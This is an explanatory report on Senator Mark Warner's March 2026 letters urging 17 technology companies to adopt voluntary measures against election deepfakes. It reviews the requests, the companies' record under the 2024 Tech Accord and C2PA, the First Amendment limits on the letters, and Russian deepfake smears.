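# Senator Mark Warner's March 2026 letters to 17 technology companies on election deepfakes

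## What are the Warner letters, and why were they sent in March 2026?

On March 16, 2026, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote to 17 technology companies about deepfakes, which are realistic video, audio or images, made or altered with AI, that show real people saying or doing things they did not. The letters went to Adobe, Anthropic, Bluesky, Canva, Cohere, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney, OpenAI, Pinterest, Reddit, Snap, Synthesia, TikTok US and xAI. Warner urged the companies to adopt 16 voluntary measures for marking, detecting and responding to manipulated media before the midterm elections on November 3.

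Warner sent all 17 companies the same letter, the text of which appears in his office's press release, *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Warner (2026) addressed each three-page copy to a chief executive, including Elon Musk at xAI and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and closed by inviting a public commitment to the measures. He threatened no penalty for companies that did nothing.

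Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term, when voters choose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. The 2026 midterms decided who would control Congress for the last two years of Donald Trump's presidency. In late March, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), Democrats seemed well placed to take the House but faced longer odds in the Senate. They won both chambers. The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026).

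### Warner's position

Warner was the senior Democrat on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which he had chaired until Republicans took over the Senate in January 2025. His office calls him the committee's vice chairman, while some press coverage, including Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*, called him its ranking member. Both titles mean the senior member of the minority party. Most Senate committees use "ranking member", but the Intelligence Committee's rules give the minority a vice chairman, who presides when the chairman is away.

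The committee oversees the CIA, the National Security Agency and the other US intelligence agencies. It deals with elections because those agencies track foreign attempts to influence them. In May 2024, for example, Warner scheduled a public hearing on threats to that year's election, with leaders from the FBI, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The letters could only be requests, partly because the committee does not write the rules for social media companies or campaign advertising.

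Warner was also on the Virginia ballot in November, and some of his requests would have helped his own campaign as well as everyone else's. He wanted platforms to help candidates authenticate their public communications and to consider separate reporting tools for impersonated public figures. According to the unofficial results in Potomac Local News' *Mark Warner wins fourth Senate term, defeating Bert Mizusawa* (2026), he beat Mizusawa, a Republican, to win a fourth term, which he has called his last.

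### The terms

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from a very large body of existing material and uses them to produce new text, images, audio or video, usually from a written instruction. It makes deepfakes cheap to make. Warner mostly wrote about a wider category, "maliciously manipulated media", which includes any audio, image or video that someone has made or altered to mislead. A real clip slowed down to make a politician sound drunk would count, even if no AI was used.

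Warner divided his requests between two groups of companies. Generative AI vendors, in which he included makers of editing software, make products that create or change media. Distributors are the social media platforms and other services that spread that media to the public. His requests to both groups depend on three techniques for telling where a piece of media came from.

Provenance is information about where a file came from and how it has been changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, has a standard that lets cameras, AI image generators and editing programs attach this information to a file as "content credentials". The device or program signs the record cryptographically, so anyone who checks it can tell whether it has been tampered with since.

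A watermark is part of the media itself. It may be visible, like a caption in the corner of a video, or a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that only software can read. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses Google's SynthID, a watermark of the second kind, together with C2PA data.

A classifier is software that estimates, from the content alone, whether AI made it. It needs no cooperation from whoever made the file, but its estimate can be wrong.

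Warner asked the companies to work on three ways to identify deepfakes: content credentials, watermarks and classifiers. Suppose someone generates a fake video of a candidate and uploads it to a social network. If the generator attached content credentials and they are still there, the network can read them and label the video. If the uploader filmed the video off a screen, the credentials are gone, but a watermark in the picture may survive. If the generator added neither, or someone stripped out both, the network has to rely on its classifier.

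### Why March

Two campaign videos immediately prompted the letters. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner pointed to AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and a Senate candidate that the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the Republican Party's campaign arm for Senate races, had released "last week". His office named neither person. The candidate was almost certainly James Talarico, the Democratic nominee in Texas. The NRSC's deepfake of him came out on March 11, the date of the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). The senator is harder to identify. The NRSC had made a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, but it did so during the 2025 government shutdown, months too early to fit.

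Those videos appear only in the press release. In the letters, Warner mentioned no party and no 2026 ad. He cited two incidents from 2024: a Russian-attributed effort to denigrate a vice-presidential candidate and a robocall in a cloned version of President Biden's voice. He conceded that they had "largely failed" to affect the elections, but argued for acting anyway because generative AI had improved enormously since then, while the federal government had made an "abrupt pullback" in the resources it put into the problem. There was also no comprehensive federal law. That left state laws and the industry's voluntary efforts, which he called "some of the only meaningful interventions" available before the vote.

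The requests also predate the ads. In May 2024 Warner wrote to the companies that had signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, a voluntary pledge from that February. His office's release, which the Falls Church News-Press ran as *Sen Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through on Commitments to Combat*, includes nine questions for them. Among other things, Warner asked whether they were attaching content credentials, whether their licences obliged resellers to do the same, whether victims of impersonation could report it, and whether the companies would join a common database of content that broke the rules. Most of the 16 measures in the 2026 letters are those questions turned into requests, so the NRSC videos explain why he wrote that week better than they explain what he requested.

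Warner sent his 2024 letters less than six months before the election. This time he wrote seven and a half months ahead, which gave companies somewhat longer to build anything they did not already have. But campaigning was already under way. Texas Democrats had picked Talarico, and Biometric Update reported that at least 15 campaign ads with AI-generated content had aired since November.

The Talarico video is a somewhat awkward example. Much of what Warner requested, such as finding impersonation campaigns, tracing files and warning victims, is aimed at fakes whose makers hide. The NRSC hid very little. It put its own logo on the ad and announced in its publicity that it had used AI. The words "AI GENERATED" were on screen for almost the whole 85 seconds, but CNN's Dale reported in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that they were small, mostly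 faint and in a bottom corner. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that he had missed them on first viewing. If a forensics expert can miss the label, most people scrolling past will too. Warner's request for "prominent visible watermarks" bears most directly on an ad like this, which was labeled but not prominently.

### Who received the letters, and who did not

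Biometric Update called the recipients the "synthetic media pipeline", from the tools that generate a fake to the sites where people watch it. The table groups the companies by their stage in that pipeline and shows which had signed the Tech Accord.

| Company | Place in the pipeline | Relevant products | Tech Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model maker | ChatGPT, image generation | Signed |
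| Anthropic | Model maker | Claude (no image, audio or video generation) | Signed |
| Cohere | Model maker | Language models for businesses | Did not sign |
| ElevenLabs | Model maker | Synthetic and cloned voices | Signed |
| Midjourney | Model maker | Image generation | Did not sign |
| Synthesia | Model maker | Videos with AI presenters | Did not sign |
| Google | Model maker and platform | Gemini, Veo; YouTube | Signed |
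| Meta | Model maker and platform | Meta AI; Facebook, Instagram | Signed |
| Microsoft | Model maker and platform | Copilot; LinkedIn | Signed |
| xAI | Model maker and platform | Grok; X | X signed, xAI did not |
| Adobe | Media software | Photoshop, Premiere | Signed |
| Canva | Media software | Online design tools | Did not sign |
| Bluesky | Platform | Bluesky | Did not sign |
| Pinterest | Platform | Pinterest | Did not sign |
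| Reddit | Platform | Reddit | Did not sign |
| Snap | Platform | Snapchat | Signed |
| TikTok US | Platform | TikTok | Signed, as TikTok |

Some companies fit more than one category. Adobe trains its own image models, called Firefly, and Canva has AI generators built into its design tools. Because Warner sent both lists of requests to every company, each had to work out which ones applied. Nearly all of them apply to Google and Meta. Anthropic, however, offers no models that generate images, video or audio, as Bernard points out, so the request to watermark media created by its products requires little of it. Its models can still write the script for a fake or help run the accounts that spread one.

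The Tech Accord gained signatories after its launch. Baker McKenzie's *Global*, a law firm's summary of the launch, names 20, and the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists 27. Nine of Warner's 17 recipients are on the longer list under their own names, if TikTok's American business counts as TikTok. A tenth, xAI, is connected to the accord through X, which signed in 2024 and which xAI bought in March 2025 in a $33 billion all-stock deal, as Fortune (2026) reported. X signed as a social network, promising what it would do as a platform. The purchase raises the question of whether that promise now also binds xAI, the company that makes Grok.

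The other seven are new: Bluesky, Canva, Cohere, Midjourney, Pinterest, Reddit and Synthesia. Midjourney is probably the most significant addition, since it makes one of the best-known image generators and had stayed out of the accord. Warner presented the letter as a follow-up to his requests after Munich, which is odd for these seven because he had sent those requests to the accord's signatories, and none of the seven had signed. He was asking companies such as Reddit to make a commitment that OpenAI had already made.

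Fifteen signatories did not receive letters, not counting LinkedIn and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Most of these omissions matter little. Arm designs chips, NetApp sells data storage, and Gen, McAfee and Trend Micro sell security software, so few of the 16 measures would have been relevant to them. The omissions of Amazon and Stability AI are harder to understand. Amazon sells image and video generators through its cloud business. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a family of image models that anyone can download and run on their own computer, where no company can check that a watermark stays on.

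Neither list includes the video generator Runway, the messaging service Telegram, or Truth Social, which Trump's media company owns. In the press release, Warner's office gave no reason for its selection.

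## What exactly did the letters ask the companies to do?

Warner's 17 letters differ only in the name, job title and address at the top. They all contain the same grammatical error, "a separate reporting tools".

Warner made 16 requests, six to generative AI vendors and ten to distributors. The table groups them by purpose because several requests to vendors closely resemble requests to distributors.

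| Purpose | Group | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Marking media | Vendors | Attach content credentials and other signs of origin, including metadata and visible watermarks, to any media made with their products |
| Marking media | Distributors | Set and enforce clear terms of service on generated and manipulated media, and consider requiring visual markers |
| Marking media | Distributors | Screen uploads for credentials, watermarks and similar signals, to check that the content fits the terms of service |
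| Marking media | Distributors | Work with candidates and election officials on using credentials or other authentication tools for their own posts |
| Passing duties to resellers | Vendors | Write licences that oblige companies reselling or repackaging their tools to mark media too |
| Sharing detection tools | Vendors | Share detection methods or classifiers with distributors, other vendors and trustworthy news organizations |
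| Sharing detection tools | Distributors | Build or buy classifiers for media that carries no marks, and share the methods with other distributors |
| Sharing detection tools | Distributors | Consider open-sourcing tools that identify, catalogue or track AI-made and AI-altered content |
| Sharing detection tools | Distributors | Start exchanging information with other platforms on detecting malicious content |
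| Verifying media for journalists | Vendors | Run "rapid-response" channels through which verified media and civil society groups can use their detection tools |
| Verifying media for journalists | Distributors | Enlist independent media and civil society groups to verify media, produce authenticated media and educate the public |
| Helping impersonated people | Vendors | Give victims a way to report content, and consider separate tools for public figures and vulnerable groups |
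| Helping impersonated people | Vendors | Look for impersonation campaigns that use their products, and contact victims promptly |
| Helping impersonated people | Distributors | Give victims a way to report violations, and consider separate tools for public figures and vulnerable groups |
| Helping impersonated people | Distributors | Look for impersonation campaigns on their platforms, and contact victims promptly |
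| Publishing records of violations | Distributors | Keep a public database of media that broke their terms of service, especially election-related media |

### What the companies would have to build or pay for

Marking media is partly an engineering job. A vendor's software has to write signed credentials into each file it exports, and the vendor has to keep its signing keys safe. Visible watermarks are more of a commercial problem, because people pay for these products partly to get clean images. Warner wanted "prominent" watermarks on "any media created using your products", with no exceptions. Taken literally, this would require Canva to watermark birthday invitations and Adobe to watermark a wedding photo that someone had only brightened. Warner probably did not mean that, but he gave no threshold for when a watermark is required.

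A platform would need software that reads the marks when a file arrives, and moderators who act on what it finds. Warner asked for clear rules but did not tell platforms what those rules should be. A platform whose terms plainly allowed unlabeled deepfakes of politicians could therefore do what he asked by screening every upload against those terms, even though the screening would not flag the deepfakes. Helping candidates authenticate their posts takes staff and training. The platform also has to show the credentials to viewers, because otherwise campaigns have little reason to attach them.

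The letters include a request about resellers because many apps that offer AI images or voices rent another company's model. A vendor can change its contract at little cost, but to enforce it, the vendor must audit customers or add the watermark before the output reaches them. A vendor that does either may lose business to one that does neither.

A major drawback of sharing detection tools is the loss of secrecy, because someone who gets hold of a classifier can keep altering a fake until it passes. That is presumably why Warner wanted vendors to share theirs "through trusted channels". He asked platforms only to consider open-sourcing, which gives up that protection by publishing the code for anyone to use. Platforms would also have to pay for the computing needed to run a classifier on a very large number of uploads. Exchanging information with rivals is cheaper, but it requires a common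 format and some legal work. Warner's list of malicious uses here extended well beyond elections to online harassment and sexual images made without consent.

A rapid-response channel for journalists needs people who can answer within hours, including on the weekend before an election. Each vendor would also have to decide which outlets count as "verified" or "trustworthy", terms Warner did not define. That choice would be politically sensitive because, as Bernard notes, AI companies already face accusations from the right that their models are biased against conservatives. Reporters cannot rely on chatbots to check suspicious clips instead. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests between February and August in which most popular chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material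 themselves. For the platforms, working with newsrooms and civil society groups would mostly mean providing grants, training and staff to answer emails.

Reporting tools need a form and staff to read what comes in. They make more sense on a platform than at a vendor, because a victim usually knows where a fake appeared but not which product made it. Looking for impersonation before anyone complains is harder, because the company has to examine what its users are making or posting and compare the faces and voices with samples from real people. YouTube now offers politicians a tool of this kind, called likeness detection. A senator is easy to find and warn, but a school board candidate may have no press office and no idea that such a tool exists.

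The public database is perhaps the most demanding request for platforms. It goes further than the common database in Warner's 2024 questions because he now wanted each platform to keep one that the public could see. An open archive would republish the deepfakes, so Warner allowed for privacy and safety features to avoid harming the victims again. A platform could, for instance, publish descriptions and digital fingerprints of the files and share the files themselves only with researchers. But any version would let outsiders count how often people broke the platform's rules, which gives companies a reason to resist.

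### One fake, from the voice tool to the platform

Suppose that a few days before the election, someone wants voters to hear a congressional candidate promise to close the local hospital, although the candidate never said this.

1. **Cloning the voice.** The forger uploads a minute of the candidate's real speech to an app and types the false promise. The app rents its model from a larger vendor. That vendor should put credentials and a watermark in the audio, and its licence should oblige the app to do the same. If the vendor is looking for impersonation, it could spot the candidate's voice now, before any voter has heard it, and warn the campaign.
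2. **Editing the video.** The forger lays the voice over genuine footage. Warner's marking request covers editing software too, so the program should attach credentials to the finished video. A forger who picks an editor from a company that ignores the request gets a file without them.
3. **Uploading it.** The platform screens the file for marks. If there are none, its classifier examines the content, and does so better if the voice vendor has shared its detection methods. The platform's terms of service then settle whether the video gets a label, comes down or stays up untouched.
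4. **Checking it.** A local reporter sends the clip to the vendor's rapid-response channel, though she has to guess which vendor. Fact-checking groups that work with the platform explain to voters what is wrong with the video.
5. **Helping the candidate.** The campaign reports the video to the platform and, if it can find out which tool made the voice, to the vendor. The platform's own search for impersonation may have turned it up already. The candidate posts the original footage with content credentials attached, so that people can compare.
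6. **Following the copies.** Other users repost the clip elsewhere. The first platform alerts the others, outsiders trace the copies with open-source tracking software, and an entry in the public database helps journalists recognize the video when it comes back.

Nearly all the measures Warner listed in March apply after a fake has been made. He did not ask vendors to refuse to clone a candidate's voice, which would prevent this video from being made. Nor did he ask platforms to remove such videos or require labels on them, although *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises* (Belmore, 2026) reports that in October he accused the industry of breaking its promise to remove or clearly label AI-generated election fakes.

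### Where the requests fit badly

The marking request has the least effect at Anthropic and Cohere, whose models write text rather than make images, audio or video. It might have more effect if "media" included text, but Warner did not define the word. Text watermarks exist, and Google apparently applies SynthID to text as well as pictures, according to Bernard. They would not help much with the hospital video, since a script loses its watermark when it is read aloud. The requests about impersonation are more relevant to Anthropic, which could, for example, look for accounts that use its models to write in a candidate's name.

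ElevenLabs can't put a visible watermark on a voice. It could add a spoken notice, but anyone with basic audio software can cut it out. It can still use credentials and inaudible watermarks, which Warner also requested.

Warner's list of requests for distributors only partly suits Bluesky. Other organizations can run their own servers and apps on Bluesky's open protocol, so a label that Bluesky adds to a post in its own app may not appear in other apps. Bluesky is also far smaller than Google or Meta, but Warner asked it for the same ten things.

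Some questions fit their recipients badly partly because Warner sent every company the same letter. The 2024 version, reproduced in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024), was also a form letter, but Warner marked four of its nine questions as applying only to companies that offered social media or generative AI. The two headings in the 2026 letters are less precise and do not separate companies that generate video from those that generate text.

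### How firmly Warner asked

Warner wrote, "I strongly encourage you to take the following measures", but the word "consider" weakens four of the 16 items that follow. In the two about reporting tools, it applies only to the separate tools for public figures and vulnerable groups. In the one about open-sourcing, it applies to the whole request. In the fourth, platforms should have clear terms of service but need only "consider policies to require visual markers". This case matters most because a label that viewers can see would have helped most with an ad like the NRSC's Talarico video.

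Warner set no deadline beyond a reference to "coming months", asked no questions and mentioned no penalty. His 2024 letters, sent on May 14, asked for answers by May 24, and 19 of 24 companies replied, according to Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024). Other senators writing about sexualized deepfakes in January 2026 asked for a list of policies and documents by January 29, according to WGMD's *Several U.S. Senators Send Letter to Tech Companies*. In May 2026, two House members gave seven AI companies 30 days to explain their election plans, the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

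Dropping the questions was arguably reasonable, since Warner had already asked most of them and by March wanted the companies to act rather than describe what they were doing. But because he encouraged action without requesting a reply, a company could stay silent without visibly failing to answer, as it would by missing a deadline or dodging a question. By October he was calling his next letter, to 25 companies, "fairly testy".

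Warner's March letters asked the companies for more voluntary efforts, though he called such efforts imperfect and no substitute for federal legislation. The only enforcement in the letters is platforms enforcing their own terms of service. Some accounts make the letters sound tougher than they are. The press release from Warner's office listed measures that companies "should adopt" and described them as centered partly on "means of enforcement". Biometric Update called the requests "demands" and wrote in a subheading that Warner "says voluntary promises are no longer enough".

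Biometric Update also reported that Warner warned of "weaker federal guardrails". His own phrase, which MeriTalk quoted in full, was "an abrupt pullback in federal resources". Guardrails are rules, while resources are usually money and staff. Warner said in the letters that comprehensive federal legislation was missing, which is different from saying that existing rules had weakened. MeriTalk made a similar error elsewhere, writing that he pressed platforms to enforce "stricter standards" when he had asked for clear ones.

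### Legal weight

The letters are requests, not subpoenas, so the companies have no legal duty to comply. Whether a senator may send such letters at all is a harder legal question, because they concern what other people can post. The First Amendment bars officials from coercing a company into suppressing someone else's speech, but it allows them to try persuasion.

The closest precedent is *Kennedy, Jr. v. Warren* (2023), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states. In September 2021 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon's chief executive to complain that its search results were promoting a book with false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. She asked the company to provide, within 14 days, a public report and a plan to change the algorithms. She also asked it four questions and called a pattern of conduct there "potentially unlawful". The book's authors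 and publisher sued her, arguing that she had intimidated Amazon and other booksellers.

The judges refused to order Warren to retract the letter. They considered four things: Warren's tone, whether she had regulatory authority over the company, whether the company took the letter as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences for refusing. Warren's words were strong, but she had no power to punish Amazon on her own, she named no consequence, and there was no evidence that Amazon had changed its algorithms because of her. The court held that stirring up public pressure is an ordinary part of politics. One of the three judges, Mark Bennett, agreed with the outcome but thought that a reasonable reader could find parts of her letter coercive.

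Warner's letters are milder than Warren's on nearly every point. He accused no company of breaking the law and named no post or speaker that he wanted a platform to suppress. Most of his measures add information about a video rather than remove the video. The ruling also helps him because federal courts in California and Washington state have to follow it, and 13 of the 17 letters went to addresses in those states. A threat might have made the companies act faster, but if a platform then removed someone's video, that person would have had a much better case against him.

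## What had the companies already promised, and did they keep their word?

Warner presented his March 2026 letters as a follow-up to promises the industry had made two years earlier. Ten of his 17 recipients, counting X's signature for xAI, had signed the Tech Accord, a set of eight commitments that ran only to the end of 2024. Nine of the ten later reported at least some progress on seven or more of the commitments. But the companies had worded the commitments so loosely that they were hard to break, and nobody outside the companies checked the reports.

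### What the signatories committed to

Executives from eight companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, announced the accord in Munich on February 16, 2024. Twelve others, including X, signed at the same time, according to PBS News' *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). Seven more joined later.

The signatories limited the accord to AI-generated audio, video and images that convincingly fake a candidate, an election official or another key figure in an election, or that mislead people about when, where or how to vote. They left out text and "cheapfakes", which are fakes made by traditional means, such as a slowed-down clip of a politician. They also excluded research models and products sold mainly to other businesses. The exemption for business products may have been large, and Warner's 2026 request about resellers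 covers some of that gap.

The text on the Munich Security Conference's website has eight commitments:

1. Develop and use technology to reduce the risks, by supporting work on classifiers, watermarks and signed metadata, and by "working toward" machine-readable marks on realistic AI media.
2. Assess their own models for the risks they pose.
3. Seek to detect deceptive election content on their platforms, for example with detection software, provenance data or reports from the public.
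4. Seek to "appropriately address" what they detect, while taking care to protect satire, art, education, documentaries and political speech.
5. Share best practices with one another, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals.
6. Tell the public how they deal with such content, for instance by publishing their policies.
7. Keep consulting civil society groups, academics and other experts.
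8. Support public awareness, for instance through education campaigns or open-source tools.

A platform that tried to detect fakes and found none would have kept the third commitment. The fourth doesn't commit companies to removing or labeling anything. It lists publishing policies and giving viewers context only as things a company "may" do. In October 2026, Warner accused the industry of breaking a promise to remove or clearly label election fakes, which is a firmer promise than the one in the accord.

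It was unclear whether the accord covered labeled fakes. The companies described the danger as the "intentional and undisclosed" making and spreading of deceptive content. The NRSC disclosed, in small and faint letters, that its Talarico video was AI-made, so a platform could have argued that the accord did not apply.

The accord set no penalties, no deadlines and no common way of measuring progress. Signatories had to be open with the public, but each could choose what to publish. In 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

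The signatories do not appear to have renewed the accord. The Munich Security Conference helped organize a roundtable on it in February 2025 with 25 people from technology companies, government, universities and civil society, but the conference's page on the accord mentions no new commitments. X's signature probably does not bind xAI, because the commitments had expired by the time xAI bought X in March 2025. They had expired more than 14 months before Warner listed the accord among the few meaningful protections for the midterms.

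### What Warner asked in 2024, and what he learned

In May 2024, three months after the signing, policymakers and researchers were already complaining of too little concrete action, CyberScoop reported. Warner wrote to the signatories on May 14. His office said he had written to all of them, but it never contacted the advertising company Zefr.

Several of Warner's nine questions asked for evidence of what the companies had done. In the letter, which the Falls Church News-Press printed in full, he asked how many people had engaged with the companies' education campaigns, what resources they had given independent media, and how they had worked with candidates and election officials. He also asked platforms how much their classifiers relied on help from generative AI vendors.

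Warner's office published the companies' replies in August 2024. *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024) lists 20 replies, one more than Washington Technology counted. The extra one is probably from ElevenLabs, whose reply is dated August 8, a day after the announcement. Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota did not answer.

The companies gave their strongest answers on provenance. According to summaries by the Brennan Center (2025), Adobe and OpenAI were attaching content credentials to images from Firefly and DALL-E 3, respectively. Amazon put an invisible watermark in images from its Titan generator. LinkedIn and TikTok were reading credentials on uploaded files and labeling those files.

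Some companies were frank about what they did not do. Snap put visible watermarks on images made with its own tools but did not try to detect AI content from elsewhere, because it applied the same rules to all content. Adobe thought detection tools were not yet accurate enough to rely on. X described its rules against misleading media and its Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, but did not mention provenance. Makanju (2024), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote that all provenance techniques have "strengths and limitations".

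The Brennan Center's summaries don't show any company agreeing to join the common database of rule-breaking content that Warner requested. Trend Micro was "potentially open" to sharing information, and Microsoft pointed to existing schemes that deal with child abuse material and terrorism.

Warner thanked the companies but found a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how they enforced their policies. He saw little sustained work with local media and election officials, few clear ways for people to report impersonation, and no robust system for sharing information between companies. In 2026, he asked the companies to address all four complaints.

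### The companies' own account

Fourteen signatories described their work between February and September 2024 in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), on the accord's website. Amazon, Snap and X were not among them.

Some companies had made changes that users or advertisers would notice. Google and Meta both required political advertisers to disclose realistic AI-generated content, and Meta said it would reject ads without the disclosure. TikTok, which already banned AI fakes of public officials making endorsements, extended its rules to misleading fakes that show others degrading, harassing, or politically endorsing or condemning a public figure. OpenAI trained its systems to refuse requests for images of real people. ElevenLabs prohibited impersonation of candidates and could trace a clip to the account that made it. It was also expanding the tools that stopped users from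 cloning politicians' voices. Those tools could prevent a fake from being made, which Warner did not ask vendors to do in 2026.

At least one change could make fakes harder to spot. In September 2024, weeks before the presidential election, Meta reported that it was moving its "AI info" label into a menu for content it detected had only been edited with AI. An edited video of a candidate can mislead voters as badly as one generated entirely by AI.

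The companies mostly reported how much they had done rather than how well it had worked. Microsoft had held more than 150 training sessions for over 4,700 people in 23 countries. TikTok said that more than 37 million creators had used its tool to label their own AI content. None of the 14 companies said how many election deepfakes it had caught or missed.

TikTok came closest a few months later, when it told the Brennan Center that, of the videos it removed under its integrity rules, it had found over 97 percent before anyone reported them. But those rules cover much more than deepfakes, and the percentage leaves out every video that TikTok failed to remove.

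### The Brennan Center's assessment

The fullest outside assessment is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, published on February 13, 2025. Its researchers used the replies to Warner, the updates on the accord's website and 12 companies' answers to emails they sent in December 2024. For each commitment, they rated each of a company's reports as met, partly met or not met, then gave the company the best of the three ratings.

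The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) accepted every company's claims as true, but rated a commitment "not met" if the company said nothing about it. About two-thirds of the "not met" ratings were for reports that a company had never submitted. A low score may mean that a company did the work but didn't describe it. Microsoft, for example, got "not met" for assessing its models because none of its three reports mentioned doing so.

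Of the 196 ratings in the combined scores, 75 were "met", 59 "partly met" and 62 "not met", excluding commitments that did not apply to a company. Google and OpenAI met all eight commitments, while NetApp and Zefr met none.

The signatories did best at addressing the fakes they detected, a commitment that 11 of 22 fully met. But a company could get that rating largely for having written rules. X, for example, met only this commitment, and did so with its published policies on manipulated media, impersonation and election interference. Only 6 of 21 signatories fully met the commitment to assess their models, and 6 of 23 fully met the one on public transparency.

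The researchers found many of the reports too vague to judge. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without describing how they looked for it. Anthropic said it had been "in touch" with civil society groups but gave few details. Adobe, despite its work on credentials, described no policies that directly addressed elections or misinformation. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry group as proof that it was helping the rest of the industry.

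Even a detailed report was often impossible to check, because the companies had agreed on no common measures and had given outside groups no right to audit them. The Brennan Center recommended that signatories of any future accord pay into a shared fund for independent audits. Warner did not ask for audits in his 2026 letters. The closest thing in them to outside scrutiny is the public database of rule-breaking media.

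The ratings also don't show what was in place on election day. OpenAI's perfect score depends partly on an email it sent the Brennan Center in reply to a request made six weeks after the vote. In its earlier reports, OpenAI had not mentioned assessing its models for election risks and had only partly met the commitment on detection. Overall, the companies, or at least the large ones that reported in detail, probably kept most of their promises, but partly because they had promised little that could be measured.

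### What C2PA membership adds

Warner's other example of a voluntary effort was C2PA, which develops the standard for content credentials. The table shows which recipients were on C2PA's *Membership* list in November 2026 and how the Brennan Center rated those that had signed the accord.

| Company | Accord commitments met / partly met / not met | C2PA membership |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 4 / 3 / 1 | Steering |
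| Anthropic | 4 / 3 / 1 | Not listed |
| Bluesky | Did not sign | Not listed |
| Canva | Did not sign | Contributor |
| Cohere | Did not sign | Not listed |
| ElevenLabs | 6 / 1 / 1 | General |
| Google | 8 / 0 / 0 | Steering |
| Meta | 6 / 2 / 0 | Steering |
| Microsoft | 6 / 1 / 1 | Steering |
| Midjourney | Did not sign | Not listed |
| OpenAI | 8 / 0 / 0 | Steering |
| Pinterest | Did not sign | Not listed |
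| Reddit | Did not sign | Not listed |
| Snap | 4 / 4 / 0 | Not listed |
| Synthesia | Did not sign | Contributor |
| TikTok US | 6 / 2 / 0 (as TikTok) | Steering (as TikTok Inc.) |
| xAI | 1 / 4 / 3 (X only) | Not listed |

Nine of the 17 were members of C2PA, if TikTok's American business again counts as TikTok. C2PA's contributors also include an "X", which may or may not be Musk's social network. TikTok was a general member when Warner wrote in March and moved up to the steering committee in July (C2PA, 2026).

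Steering members govern the project and join by invitation. General members apply, while the contributor level is open, according to an introduction by C2PA (2025). The membership agreement comes from the Joint Development Foundation, a nonprofit that provides the project's legal structure. Steering and general members must pay fees and belong to the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Companies that join a working group must license any patents essential to the standard royalty-free, except those they exclude in advance. This is a real concession because it lets other companies adopt the standard without paying for the licensed patents.

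Joining does not oblige a company to attach content credentials to anything. An older version of the agreement states that no member is "obligated to announce or market any products or services" based on the project. The newer version in the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025) omits that sentence. The new charter adds no duty to use the standard, but it lets the steering committee adopt policies that bind all members. A member can leave at any time by giving written notice.

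C2PA members do not necessarily use its standard across their products. In September 2024, Google was on the steering committee but was still "actively exploring" how to use content credentials in its ads, search engine and YouTube. Companies can also use the standard without joining, so Midjourney's absence from the membership list does not prove that its images lack credentials. In 2026, Warner asked for credentials on any media made with a company's products, which went well beyond what C2PA requires of its members.

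## Which 2024 incidents do the letters cite, and did similar ones occur in 2026?

In his March letters, Warner gave two examples from 2024: a Russian smear against a vice-presidential candidate, and robocalls in New Hampshire that used a clone of President Biden's voice. Russian operatives repeated the smear almost exactly in October 2026, this time against James Talarico. By then a separate Russian operation had spent weeks posting clips in which Hollywood actors seemed to tell Americans not to vote for Democrats. Outside researchers traced both campaigns to Russia. Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also said that Russia was targeting Democrats, but they relied on a classified report.

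### The smear against Tim Walz

Warner did not name the candidate, but he almost certainly meant Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota and Kamala Harris's running mate, who had been a high school teacher. In mid-October 2024, a video appeared on X in which a man claimed to be one of Walz's former students and accused Walz of sexually abusing him. It drew about 5 million views. The real former student told the Washington Post that he was not the man in the video.

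Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that specializes in staged accusations. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) notes that the operation has been publicly attributed to Russian military intelligence.

Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, described the operation's methods in NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). The operation films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces for someone else's. It posts the video on a minor account or a website posing as a news organization. Influencers with large followings, some of them for money, then spread the claim to people who already trust them. Using a real student's name probably helped too, since anyone who looked him up would have found that he existed.

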